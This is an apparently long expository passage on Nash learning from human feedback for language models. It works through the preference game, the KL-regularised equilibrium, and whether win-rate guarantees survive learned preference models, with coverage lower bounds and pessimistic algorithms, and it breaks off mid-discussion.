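# Do the win-rate guarantees of Nash learning from human feedback survive finite data and learned preference models?

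## The preference game and what its solution guarantees

Nash learning from human feedback is a method for the last stage of training a large language model, in which the model is fine-tuned on people's comparisons of its outputs. A developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on example answers, and finally adjusts it with preference data, which people provide by marking the better of two responses to the same prompt. The standard method for this final stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents as a tutorial. The developer fits a function that gives each response a numerical score, then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. Nash learning replaces the score with a game between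 two models, in which a model wins a round when people prefer its response, and trains towards the equilibrium of that game.

Nash learning from human feedback is attractive because a model at the equilibrium is guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other model. The proof is short, but it requires the true preference probabilities, which no developer knows. Developers instead have a finite set of noisy labels and a second model fitted to those labels. Before asking whether the guarantee survives that substitution, we need to establish what holds when the probabilities are known. Even then, the usual training penalty makes the guarantee weaker than the simple win-rate claim suggests.

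### Three responses and a cycle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the method, gives an example with one prompt, three possible responses A, B and C, and three labellers. The first labeller ranks the responses C, A, B from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle: two of the three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each cell below gives the probability that a random labeller prefers the row's response to the column's.

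| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The entries in such tables come from the true preference function, P*. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, P*(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a labeller drawn from the target population prefers y to y′. The probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one: P*(y ≻ y′ | x) + P*(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1.

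A policy, written π, is a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The win rate of π over π′ under P* is the average of P* over random prompts, with y drawn from π and y′ from π′:

P*(π ≻ π′) = E[ P*(y ≻ y′ | x) ]

A policy that always answers A has a win rate of 2/3 over one that always answers B, but only 1/3 over one that always answers C. Each answer loses to another more often than it wins. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time does better in the worst case. Its win rate against A is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2. Its win rate against B and C is also 1/2, so it ties with every mixture of the three.

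Munos and colleagues make this into a game. Two players each choose a policy. The first receives P*(π ≻ π′) and the second receives the rest, 1 − P*(π ≻ π′). The Nash policy π* is the one with the best worst case:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P*(π ≻ π′)

When both players use the solution, neither gains by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. In the table above, it is the even mixture. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the equilibrium has to be a mixture whenever no single response has majority support.

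### Why the Nash policy wins at least half the time

Let v be the highest win rate that a policy can secure against its worst rival. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places, and swapping the two players turns every win rate into one minus itself:

v = max_π min_π′ P*(π ≻ π′) = min_π′ max_π P*(π ≻ π′)

min_π′ max_π P*(π ≻ π′) = 1 − max_π′ min_π P*(π′ ≻ π) = 1 − v

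Hence v = 1/2, so the Nash policy, which attains v, wins at least half the time against any rival. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) call this property robust alignment in *COMAL*.

The concept predates its use on language models. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for a learner that repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins, as when a search engine interleaves two rankings of documents and records how the user responds. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner, a single action that beats every other, but the table above has none. Dudík and colleagues allowed the learner to randomise and called the solution the von Neumann winner, a distribution over actions that beats or ties every action. It exists for every table of preferences. Adding copies of an action can change the winner under the Borda rule (highest win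 rate against a random opponent) or the Copeland rule (most pairwise victories), but it does not change the von Neumann winner. This matters for language models because they can word the same answer in countless ways.

The guarantee holds for each prompt, because a rival that could win more than half the time on one prompt could copy the Nash policy on all the others and win more than half the time overall. However, it does not hold for each labeller. If 60% of the population prefers one response to every alternative, that response is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always produces it, even though the other 40% may prefer the alternative in every comparison. The guarantee also only compares policies with each other, so it can hold even if every available response is poor. Finally, the proof uses the minimax theorem, which requires a set of policies closed under mixing. The set of all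 distributions over responses meets this requirement, but the set of policies that a fixed network architecture can represent may not.

### Why a game and not a score

Reward-based training normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score r and sets

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Zeng and colleagues derive the model by assuming that the labeller perceives each response's score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, then picks the response with the higher total. Under this model, a majority prefers y to y′ exactly when r(y) exceeds r(y′). The model therefore cannot represent a cycle, which would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). When all pairs are equally frequent in the data, the best fit to the three-response table gives all three responses equal scores and predicts 1/2 for every pair. Each prediction is off by 1/6,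 and collecting more labels does not reduce this error.

Small asymmetries then have large effects. The same table also describes a population of three equal groups, each with one firm preference (A over B, B over C, or C over A) and otherwise indifferent. Munos and colleagues vary the group sizes slightly. If the C-over-A group shrinks to 30.3% and the other two grow to 34.8% each, response A has the highest score by a small margin. A policy that maximises the score then always produces A, although about 65% of labellers still prefer C to A. If the C-over-A group grows slightly instead, the score-maximising policy always produces C. The Nash policy changes by only a few percentage points. In the first case, it produces A and C 34.8% of the time each, and B 30.3%.

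It is less clear how often real preferences contain cycles. Dudík and colleagues stress that a population's preferences can cycle even if each member's are consistent, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments by May (1954) and Tversky (1969) as evidence against transitive choice. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add that Bradley-Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice. That is weak evidence of cycles, because noisy labels limit any model's accuracy. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model that can represent cycles because it reads both responses at once. Its accuracy on held-out summaries peaked at about 0.78, compared with 0.76 for a reward model of the same size. The game works whether or not cycles are common, which is a better argument for using it.

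A second argument applies even where Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint makes any policy produce the first response twice as often as the second. The highest average score, about 0.73, comes from giving the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Always giving the third response scores only 0.69, yet labellers prefer it to the mixed policy 50 times in 99. The margin is tiny, but Munos and colleagues use this example to show that maximising a score and maximising a win rate are different objectives when policies are constrained, as they always are in practice.

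### What the KL penalty does to the promise

Developers rarely train on the plain game. They add a penalty that holds the policy close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model they started from. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref), the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The payoff of the KL-regularised game is

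J(π, π′) = P*(π ≻ π′) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π′‖π_ref)

The penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference has weight 1/η, where η (eta) is the regularisation parameter, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. Munos and colleagues write τ for 1/η and chose τ = 0.008 in their experiments, or η = 125. Ye and colleagues justify the penalty mainly on the grounds that a learned preference model is accurate only near its training data. They add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto single answers.

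This game has exactly one equilibrium, and at that equilibrium the policy π_η has an explicit form:

π_η(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(η · P*(y ≻ π_η | x))

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's win rate. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution with the quantal response equilibrium of economics, in which players choose better moves more often but don't always choose the best one.

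To measure how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium, theorists use the duality gap, which Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, define as

DualGap(π₁, π₂) = max over π of J(π, π₂) − min over π′ of J(π₁, π′)

The duality gap adds up what each player could still gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly at the equilibrium. If both players use the same policy π and the gap is g, then by symmetry J(π, π′) is at least 1/2 − g/2 for every rival π′. In the plain game, where J is the win rate, a gap of 0.02 therefore means that π wins at least 49% of the time against any rival.

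With the penalty in place, the guarantee changes form. Against itself π_η scores exactly 1/2, because the two penalties cancel, and at an equilibrium no rival can push J any lower. So J(π_η, π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

P*(π_η ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) [ KL(π_η‖π_ref) − KL(π′‖π_ref) ]

Any rival that is at least as close to the reference as π_η still beats π_η at most half the time. A rival farther from the reference may win more often, and the upper limit on its win rate rises with its distance. This holds even when P* is known exactly.

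The inequality is somewhat pessimistic. A lemma by Zhang and colleagues states that falling short of a best response costs exactly 1/η times a KL divergence. Applied at the equilibrium, it supplies the missing term and turns the bound into an equality:

P*(π_η ≻ π′) = 1/2 + (1/η) [ KL(π_η‖π_ref) − KL(π′‖π_ref) + KL(π′‖π_η) ]

Suppose only two responses exist, G and H, that 90% of labellers prefer G, and that the reference produces G 1% of the time. With η = 10, the equilibrium multiplies the odds of G by e⁴, about 55, which raises G from 1% to roughly 36%. A rival that always answers G then beats the equilibrium policy in 76% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy wins 24%. The inequality alone guarantees it only 14%, and the extra KL term accounts for the other ten points.

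At η = 125 the multiplier in this example is e⁵⁰, and the equilibrium produces G almost always unless the reference gives it a probability near e⁻⁵⁰ or lower. A text of a few hundred tokens can easily have a probability below that level, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Whole models can also be far apart. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. For a rival that far from the reference, and an equilibrium policy that has stayed close to it, the inequality at η = 125 gives only a negative lower bound on the win rate. The true win rate may still be respectable, since the extra term is then also large, but the inequality does not guarantee it.

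This explains why papers on the same game describe its solution so differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that the regularised equilibrium lacks robust alignment, and they repair this by solving the game repeatedly, each time moving the reference to the latest policy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, describe an "unavoidable bias" when the duality gap is measured in the original game. Ye and colleagues say that once η is large enough to neglect the penalty, a policy within ε of the equilibrium has a win rate of at least 0.5 − ε against any policy. All three statements are correct. A developer who knew P* would simply raise η, but when P* is unknown, a larger η lets the policy move farther from the labelled responses, so Ye and colleagues treat η as a measure of how much the developer trusts the preference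 signal.

### From the true preferences to a learned model

In practice, the developer replaces P* with a learned preference model, P-hat. The developer draws prompts and samples two responses to each, usually from the starting model or a stronger one, and labellers pick a winner in each pair. The developer then fits P-hat by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that makes the recorded winners most probable, and trains the policy in the game using P-hat to compute the payoffs.

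Munos and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted P-hat, a 3-billion-parameter preference model, to 92,820 comparisons, then trained a smaller network as the policy for 10,000 steps. At each step, the policy and an opponent policy each generated a summary, and P-hat's output was the reward. PaLM 2 Large, a larger language model, compared the finished models in place of human raters.

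The two-line proof works for P-hat just as it does for P*, provided that P-hat(y ≻ y′) and P-hat(y′ ≻ y) sum to one. A network that reads the two responses in order does not automatically satisfy this condition. The proof then shows that the resulting policy wins at least half the time under P-hat. Its win rate under P* can still fall below one half, for four reasons.

The developer may have too few labels. Each label is one random outcome, with its probability given by P*. With a hundred labels on A against B in the table above, the estimate of the true 2/3 has a standard error of nearly 0.05, and halving that error takes four hundred labels. Preference datasets spread their labels over a great many pairs, so most of the probabilities in P-hat have to be inferred from labels on similar pairs.

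The labelled data may have poor coverage because its responses come only from the policies used to generate them, while the guarantee covers every possible rival, including those whose responses look nothing like the data. Extra labels from the same source improve P-hat where it was already good. Ye and colleagues expect heavy training against P-hat to exploit the regions where it is unreliable, so that the policy looks better under P-hat but does worse under P*, which is known as over-optimisation.

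P-hat can converge to the wrong function if the model class is wrong or the labels are biased, and more data of the same kind then makes the estimate more precise without removing the error. Theorems in this field generally assume realisability, meaning that P* belongs to the class of functions the developer is fitting. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to cyclic preferences violates this assumption. Labels are biased when the labellers do not represent the target population, or when they make systematic mistakes because they lack time or attention.

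Finally, optimisation may be incomplete. Even under P-hat, the guarantee holds only for the exact equilibrium, and a policy that falls short of it has a positive duality gap in the learned game. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to the regularised equilibrium when the policy is a table of probabilities, but the version they ran on language models takes a single gradient step where the proof requires solving an optimisation problem exactly.

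## The case that the guarantee carries over to a learned preference model

Errors in P-hat can push a policy's true win rate below one half, but not necessarily far below. Those who expect the guarantee to carry over argue that the shortfall cannot exceed the error in the learned preference model. They add that with the KL penalty, when the error is small, the shortfall is much smaller than the error.

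### A bound from uniform accuracy

Suppose that P-hat is within ε of P* for every prompt and every pair of responses. Let π_plug be the plug-in solution, meaning the equilibrium that a developer computes by treating P-hat as the truth. In the plain game, π_plug wins at least half the time under P-hat against any rival π′. A win rate is an average of preference probabilities, so replacing P-hat with P* changes it by at most ε:

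P*(π_plug ≻ π′) ≥ P-hat(π_plug ≻ π′) − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε

No rival can therefore win more than 1/2 + ε of its comparisons with π_plug. Each player could gain at most ε by switching, so the duality gap is at most 2ε. For example, if P-hat is never wrong by more than three percentage points, π_plug wins at least 47% of the time against any policy.

The same argument covers the KL-regularised game. The KL penalties do not depend on the preference function, so they are the same under P-hat and P*, and J(π_plug, π′) is at least 1/2 − ε. A rival far from the reference policy may still win more than 1/2 + ε of the time, just as it may win more than half the time when P* is known.

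Label noise, biased labellers and a model class that cannot represent P* all count towards ε in the same way. The Bradley-Terry fit to the cyclic table in the previous section is off by 1/6 on every pair of different responses, and the bound still guarantees a win rate of at least one third.

As before, P-hat must be complementary, meaning that its outputs for the two orders of a pair sum to one. Otherwise the value of the learned game may be as low as 1/2 − ε, and the guarantee weakens to 1/2 − 2ε. The developer can fix this by querying the model in both orders and averaging P-hat(y ≻ y′) with 1 − P-hat(y′ ≻ y). The average is complementary and its error is still at most ε, but each pair requires a second query.

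In the plain game the bound is also tight. If G and H are the only responses, 52% of labellers prefer G, and P-hat estimates this share at just below 50%, the plug-in solution always answers H and wins 48% of the time against G. The KL penalty reduces this loss. With η = 20, a reference policy that gives G and H equal probability, and a P-hat of exactly 50%, the plug-in solution chooses G and H equally often. A rival that favours G wins more often but incurs a KL penalty, so it can raise its regularised payoff by at most about 0.001, a twentieth of the 0.02 error in P-hat.

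The argument's weak point is that it requires P-hat to be accurate on every pair. Fitting a model to data controls its average error on pairs like those in the data, but a single badly misjudged pair can make ε large. The derivation only uses pairs in which one response comes from π_plug, but this helps less than it might because we don't know which responses π_plug will produce until the model is fitted.

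### From average error to the equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in the KL-regularised game. Their payoffs run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a win rate P becomes a payoff g = 2P − 1. On this scale, an error of 0.02 is one percentage point of win rate. The scale also halves the parameter η, so the 125 that Munos and colleagues used becomes 62.5.

The algorithm chooses, from a class of candidate preference functions, the one that best fits the n recorded outcomes in squared error, then solves the game for that function exactly. Earlier methods, including that of Ye and colleagues, added pessimism, scoring each policy by the worst preference function still consistent with the data. Their proven error bounds shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues omit the pessimism and prove a rate of 1/n. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten therefore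 requires ten times the data, compared with a hundred times at the older rate.

The argument starts from an error bound for least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function's average squared error on pairs from the same distribution as the data is at most a constant times log(class size/δ)/n.

The proof then uses the fact that the best response to any opponent, like the regularised equilibrium, is a softmax. Each response's score is its log-probability under the reference policy plus η times its average payoff against the opponent. If an error shifts every score by at most s, the KL divergence between the old softmax and the new one is at most s²/2. A payoff error of ε shifts the scores by at most ηε, so the divergence is at most η²ε²/2. The loss from falling short of a best response is 1/η times the divergence, so it is at most ηε²/2. This bound is proportional to the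 square of the error, as in the example of G and H.

That calculation holds the opponent still. In the learned game the opponent has moved too, and each player is responding to the other's shift, so small errors could in principle feed on each other. Zhang and colleagues rule this out with a stability lemma. Let E be the unilateral error: the largest error, over all responses, in a response's average payoff against the true Nash policy. Then for each prompt

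‖π_plug − π_η‖₁ ≤ 2ηE

where π_η is the true regularised equilibrium and the distance adds up the changes in probability over all responses and both players.

To prove it, write d for the difference between the learned and true equilibria, and Δ for the matrix of errors in the payoffs, arranged so that it acts on both players' policies at once. The KL penalty curves the objective strongly enough to give

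‖d‖₁² / (2η) ≤ ⟨Δπ_plug, d⟩ = ⟨Δπ_η, d⟩ + ⟨Δd, d⟩

One player's gain is the other's loss, so Δ is skew-symmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns flips the sign of every entry. For any such matrix, ⟨Δd, d⟩ is zero. The remaining term is at most E times ‖d‖₁, and dividing both sides by ‖d‖₁ gives the lemma. This step works in every two-player zero-sum game and does not rely on complementary preferences.

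The term that vanishes would have required accurate payoffs wherever the learned policy had drifted. The remaining term is the unilateral error E, the error on pairs where one response comes from the true Nash policy. With η = 20 and E = 0.02, the two players' policies together move by at most 0.8. In the symmetric preference game, each policy then moves by at most 0.4, so at most a fifth of its probability shifts to different responses. The total distance cannot exceed 4 in any case, so the lemma gives a meaningful bound only when E is below 2/η, which is 0.1 here.

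Zhang and colleagues bound one player's share of the duality gap by (2η + 10η³) times the average of E² over prompts. The cubic term arises because the equilibrium moves in proportion to η, and this movement adds to the bound in proportion to η times its square.

The last step links E to the data through a coverage constant C. For any pair of responses, consider how far two candidate functions can disagree about that pair, relative to their average disagreement on the data. C limits the average of this ratio (squared) when one response comes from the true Nash policy and the other from any policy at all. This is unilateral coverage, which earlier work found to be necessary in the worst case. The theorem is then

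DualGap ≤ constant · (η + η³) · C · log(class size/δ) / n

The theorem assumes realisability, a finite class of candidate functions, independently drawn comparisons and unilateral coverage. It also assumes that the developer solves the learned game exactly, though Zhang and colleagues analyse an iterative method as well. It does not cover biased labels, because it treats each label as the true payoff plus noise that averages to zero.

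### How large the constants are

A 1/n rate is useful only if its constants are not too large. Suppose again that the payoff error is at most ε everywhere, now on the scale from −1 to 1. The simple argument bounds the full duality gap by 2ε. The proof by Zhang and colleagues bounds it by 2(2η + 10η³)ε², where the leading 2 appears because both players contribute. The squared bound is smaller only when ε is below 1/(2η + 10η³). At η = 1 that threshold is 1/12, or about four percentage points of win rate. At η = 20 it is 0.0000125, and no preference dataset could plausibly make the error that small.

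This comparison is between upper bounds, and the true loss may be far smaller than either. It is also a little unfair to the theorem, which requires accuracy only on pairs involving the true Nash policy, while the simple argument requires it on pairs involving the learned one. Still, the theorem gives a better bound than the simple argument only at values of η where training changes the policy very little. In the earlier example of a response that 90% of labellers prefer, η = 1 on this scale raises its probability only from 1% to about 2.2%.

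Much of the growth in η comes from the choice of proof. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the 1/n rate to games with any number of players whose interests need not be opposed. Its proof avoids the cubic term by measuring the error against the opponents' learned policies instead of the true Nash policy, which the earlier theorem uses.

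Their argument is easy to follow in the preference game. The most that a rival can score against π_plug is a soft maximum of its responses' win rates over π_plug. Replacing P-hat with P* changes this soft maximum in two ways. There is a first-order change, equal to the average error over π_plug's own responses, and a remainder of at most ηε²/2. The average over π_plug's own responses is simply its win rate against itself, which is 1/2 under both functions, so the first-order change is zero. Hence

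J(π_plug, π′) ≥ 1/2 − (η/2)ε²

and the duality gap is at most ηε². This beats 2ε whenever ε is below 2/η. At η = 20 the threshold is 0.1, which is thousands of times more generous than the threshold from the cubic bound. Chen and Zhang do not state the result for a uniform error, but it follows directly from an intermediate step of their proof.

The two bounds require very different amounts of data. The appendix of Zhang and colleagues gives explicit constants for the least-squares step, which imply an average squared error of at most about 43 · log(2 · class size/δ)/n. Suppose the class has only a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05, and the coverage constant is 1. Under the cubic bound, guaranteeing a duality gap of at most 0.1 at η = 20 takes about 1.2 billion comparisons. Under the bound ηε², it takes about 150,000, provided that the data cover the learned policy equally well.

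But a million candidates is a very small class. The preference model of Munos and colleagues had 3 billion parameters. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, the logarithm of the number of possible models is about 33 billion, and they had 92,820 comparisons. The formula then gives an upper bound of about 15 million on the average squared error, which can't exceed 4 anyway. Zhang and colleagues note that standard measures of complexity can replace the raw count, and large networks often generalise far better than their parameter counts would suggest. But someone would have to measure that effective complexity for a language model before using the theorem to calculate a guarantee on its win rate.

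### Coverage that a developer can arrange

Unilateral coverage is defined in terms of the true Nash policy, which the developer is trying to find, so a developer cannot check whether the data suffice without already knowing that policy. Chen and Zhang, who also co-wrote *Beyond Pessimism*, call the condition circular for this reason and define coverage relative to the reference policy instead.

An earlier paper had already used the reference policy in this way for the preference game itself. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study what they call greedy sampling, which means fitting P-hat by maximum likelihood and using its Nash policy as it stands. Their starting point is that the KL penalty confines every candidate equilibrium to the neighbourhood of the reference. Preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential factor in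 the softmax can change a response's probability by at most a factor of e^η in either direction:

e^(−η) ≤ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^η

The rival's best response stays within the same limits, because the penalty applies to the rival too. Data that cover pairs of responses from the reference policy therefore cover, to some degree, every pair that can arise in the regularised game. A developer can meet this condition by using the reference policy to generate both responses in every comparison, which makes the coverage constant 1.

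Wu and colleagues prove that one player's share of the duality gap falls below a target t once the number of comparisons reaches

8η · (e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) · C_ref · log(class size/δ) / t

where C_ref is the coverage constant for the reference policy paired with itself. This is again a 1/n rate without pessimism. The theorem assumes realisability, a finite class and complementary preference functions.

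The bound of Wu and colleagues grows exponentially with η. Their payoffs run from 0 to 1, so η is again on the win-rate scale. The factor multiplying C_ref is about 95,000 at η = 1 and about 2 × 10³⁹ at η = 10. At η = 125, the value from Munos and colleagues, it contains e¹⁰⁰⁰. Wu and colleagues leave open whether such factors are necessary. The exponent can probably be reduced, since the corresponding factor in Chen and Zhang's theorem is only e^(2η) for two players, although that theorem requires stronger coverage. The simulations of Wu and colleagues do not show whether such large factors are necessary, because they collect new comparisons during training, use six possible actions and keep η at 3 or below.

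This result qualifies a claim in *Beyond Pessimism*, where Zhang and colleagues describe their theorem as, to their knowledge, the first offline guarantee for KL-regularised games without pessimism. They do not cite the greedy sampling paper, which appeared about six months earlier. For the preference game, Wu and colleagues were the first both to prove the 1/n rate and to avoid pessimism. The later theorem applies to zero-sum games in general, and it assumes a different kind of coverage, which replaces exponential growth in η with cubic growth.

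| Result | What the data must cover | Growth of the bound with η | Payoff scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | the reference policy paired with itself | η³e^(8η) | 0 to 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | the true Nash policy paired with any rival | η³ | −1 to 1 |
| Chen and Zhang, two players | the reference policy paired with any rival | ηe^(2η) | 0 to 1 |

Covering "any rival" is hard when the responses are texts. Chen and Zhang define coverage by a ratio of probabilities, so if the data would contain some possible response with probability e⁻⁵⁰, the coverage constant is at least e⁵⁰. Zhang and colleagues use a less strict definition that accounts for generalisation. If the candidate functions can disagree about an unusual response only when they also disagree about common ones, data on the common ones are enough. Whether a neural preference model meets this condition is an empirical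 question.

### The fast rate and the plain win rate

All three theorems bound the duality gap of the regularised game. A developer who wants a plain win-rate guarantee also has to account for the penalty. Against a rival whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K, the payoff of the plug-in solution, on the scale from −1 to 1, can fall below zero by as much as

K/η + (statistical loss)

The first term shrinks as η grows, but the statistical loss increases, so the developer has to balance them. If the loss grows like η³/n, the best η grows like n^(1/4) and the total shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/4). If the loss grows exponentially in η, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues, η can grow no faster than log n and the shortfall shrinks like 1/log n. The bound ηε² gives the fastest rate, 1/√n, provided the data still cover the learned policy as η grows.

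For the plain guarantee, even the best of these results gives the ordinary statistical rate of 1/√n rather than 1/n. The uniform bound does not depend on η. If a developer could make P-hat accurate on every pair, they could weaken the penalty as much as they liked, and in the limit of zero penalty the plug-in solution would still win at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons.

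## The case that it fails on a fixed dataset

No fixed dataset can make P-hat accurate on every pair of responses, because almost all possible pairs are missing from it. Sceptics of the guarantee argue that this rules out any claim that covers every rival policy. More labels from the same source may not make P-hat more accurate on pairs that labellers never see.

### Two worlds behind the same data

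Suppose a dataset has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. Labellers have compared A with B and C with B, but never A with C, as would happen if a developer tested each new response against the same baseline, B. After many labels, the developer knows those two win rates almost exactly, but the win rate of A against C could be either of the values below.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
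| A's win rate over B (in the data) | 90% | 90% |
| C's win rate over B (in the data) | 75% | 75% |
| A's win rate over C (never compared) | 75% | 25% |
| Nash policy | always A | always C |

Both worlds give the same probability to any set of labels that the developer could collect, so no algorithm can tell them apart. A policy that always produces A is the Nash policy in world 1, but in world 2 it loses 75% of its comparisons with C. The best hedge is to produce A and C half the time each. In either world, the strongest rival then wins 62.5% of comparisons, so the policy wins 37.5%. No algorithm can guarantee a higher win rate, however many labels it has. If A's win rate over C could be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible guarantee falls to 25%.

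Neither world contains a cycle, but only world 1 fits the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for C over B imply odds of 3 to 1 for A over C. A developer who assumes that every response has a score can therefore work out the missing comparison from the other two. Developers adopt the preference game partly to avoid that assumption, but without the assumption they can't make the inference.

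Drawing both responses from the same policy removes this gap, since a policy that produces both A and C will eventually produce them as a pair. The gap remains for any response the policy never produces. Suppose the data contain only A and B, in equal numbers, and labellers split evenly between them. In one world consistent with these data, everyone prefers C to A, but 70% prefer B to C. In a second, A and B swap roles. Always answering B is an equilibrium in the first world, and always answering A is one in the second, so the data contain plenty of examples of the equilibrium response either way. Yet no policy can guarantee a win rate above about 41% in both worlds. The policy that achieves 41% produces C, which has no labels, three times in seven.

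Training on scores doesn't have this difficulty, because a policy's average score depends only on its own responses. A cautious learner can give unfamiliar responses low scores and avoid them. In a preference game, the rival can still produce unfamiliar responses, and the policy's win rate depends on those too.

### What the lower bounds prove

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) turns this kind of example into a theorem. The weakest condition it considers requires the data to cover only the pairs that arise when both players use the equilibrium. Unilateral coverage also requires every pair that arises when only one player uses it, and uniform coverage requires every possible pair.

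Cui and Du's counterexample is a pair of games with two actions for each player. In both games, the data contain the exact payoffs of three of the four action combinations. The missing payoff is 0 in one game and 1 in the other, which moves the equilibrium to the opposite corner of the payoff table. Any algorithm's output therefore has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Because one missing combination is enough to cause this error, they conclude that unilateral coverage is necessary. They also give a pessimistic algorithm for which it is sufficient.

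Those two games cannot be preference games, because exchanging the players does not turn each payoff into its complement. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) avoids this problem with a construction that has the required symmetry. The developer knows that the true preference function is one of two. Under each, some equilibrium policy produces no response more than twice as often as the policy that generated the data. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 under one of the two functions. Payoffs there run from −1 to 1, so a gap of 1/8 means that the strongest rival wins about 53% of the time. The gap can be larger, as in the example with the unlabelled C, where it is about 0.34 on the same scale.

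In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that covering only the equilibrium is also not enough in games with several players where the algorithm sees only comparisons between whole episodes of play. An algorithm that succeeded with comparisons could be turned into one that succeeds with ordinary payoffs, which earlier counterexamples rule out. They also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. In their simulations, adding trivial episodes to expert demonstrations significantly improved the learned policies, which makes sense if the data must show what the equilibrium beats as well as the equilibrium itself. But these results are for games between agents with Bradley-Terry labels, so they are little evidence of how much data a language model needs.

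Unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case. The counterexamples show that some game defeats every algorithm when a pair is missing, not that every game does. A developer who has never compared a good answer with a string of random characters probably loses nothing, but a theorem that covers every possible table of preferences must also cover labellers who prefer the random characters. A guarantee that needs less coverage therefore requires an assumption about how preferences on one pair relate to preferences on another.

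### The pessimistic algorithm and its bound

Ye and colleagues accept that the data leave many preference functions open, and look for the policy with the best worst case over all of them. They start with the usual maximum-likelihood fit, P-hat. Around it they build a set of plausible functions: every P in the model class whose squared differences from P-hat, added up over the n comparisons in the data, come to at most log(class size/δ). Given realisability, P* belongs to this set with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then solves

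π_pess = argmax over π of min over π′ of min over plausible P of J_P(π, π′)

where J_P is the KL-regularised payoff computed with P in place of P*. With high probability, the result satisfies

J(π_pess, π′) ≥ 1/2 − 4β√(C/n) for every rival π′, with β² = 2 log(class size/δ)

The proof has three steps. If P* is in the plausible set, the value of π_pess under P* is at least its pessimistic value. The algorithm chose π_pess because it has the highest pessimistic value, so that value is at least as high as the pessimistic value of the true equilibrium, π_η. The pessimistic value of π_η falls below 1/2 only to the extent that functions in the plausible set differ on π_η's own win rates, so their differences on other policies don't affect the bound.

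The coverage coefficient C measures that disagreement relative to the data:

C = max over π′ and P of [average of P(π_η ≻ π′ | x) − P-hat(π_η ≻ π′ | x)]² / average over the data of [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − P-hat(y ≻ y′ | x)]²

The numerator averages the difference over prompts and then squares it, while the denominator squares the difference on each pair from the data distribution and then averages. C is small if every function in the model class that differs from P-hat on the equilibrium's win rates also differs from it on the data. It is infinite if some function in the class matches P-hat on all the data but differs on a pair that involves the equilibrium, as in both examples above. C therefore measures unilateral coverage relative to the model class.

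With a class of a million functions and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a payoff of at least 0.45 takes about 215,000 × C comparisons. That is feasible when C is 1, though the class is again unrealistically small.

Ye and colleagues also prove a version of the bound in which C need not be small for every rival. Any well-covered rival can replace the worst one in the analysis, but this adds the difference between the two rivals' pessimistic payoffs against π_η to the bound. The substitution helps when the substitute is nearly as strong, but not with a response like the unlabelled response C. The pessimistic payoff is calculated as if such a response could beat the equilibrium every time, so no well-covered rival comes close to it.

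The first version of the paper was titled *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback under General KL-Regularized Preference*. The current version includes thanks to Lazic and Szepesvari in connection with a "technical gap in the first version". It isn't clear which revision closed the gap, but the offline theorem changed in two ways that matter here.

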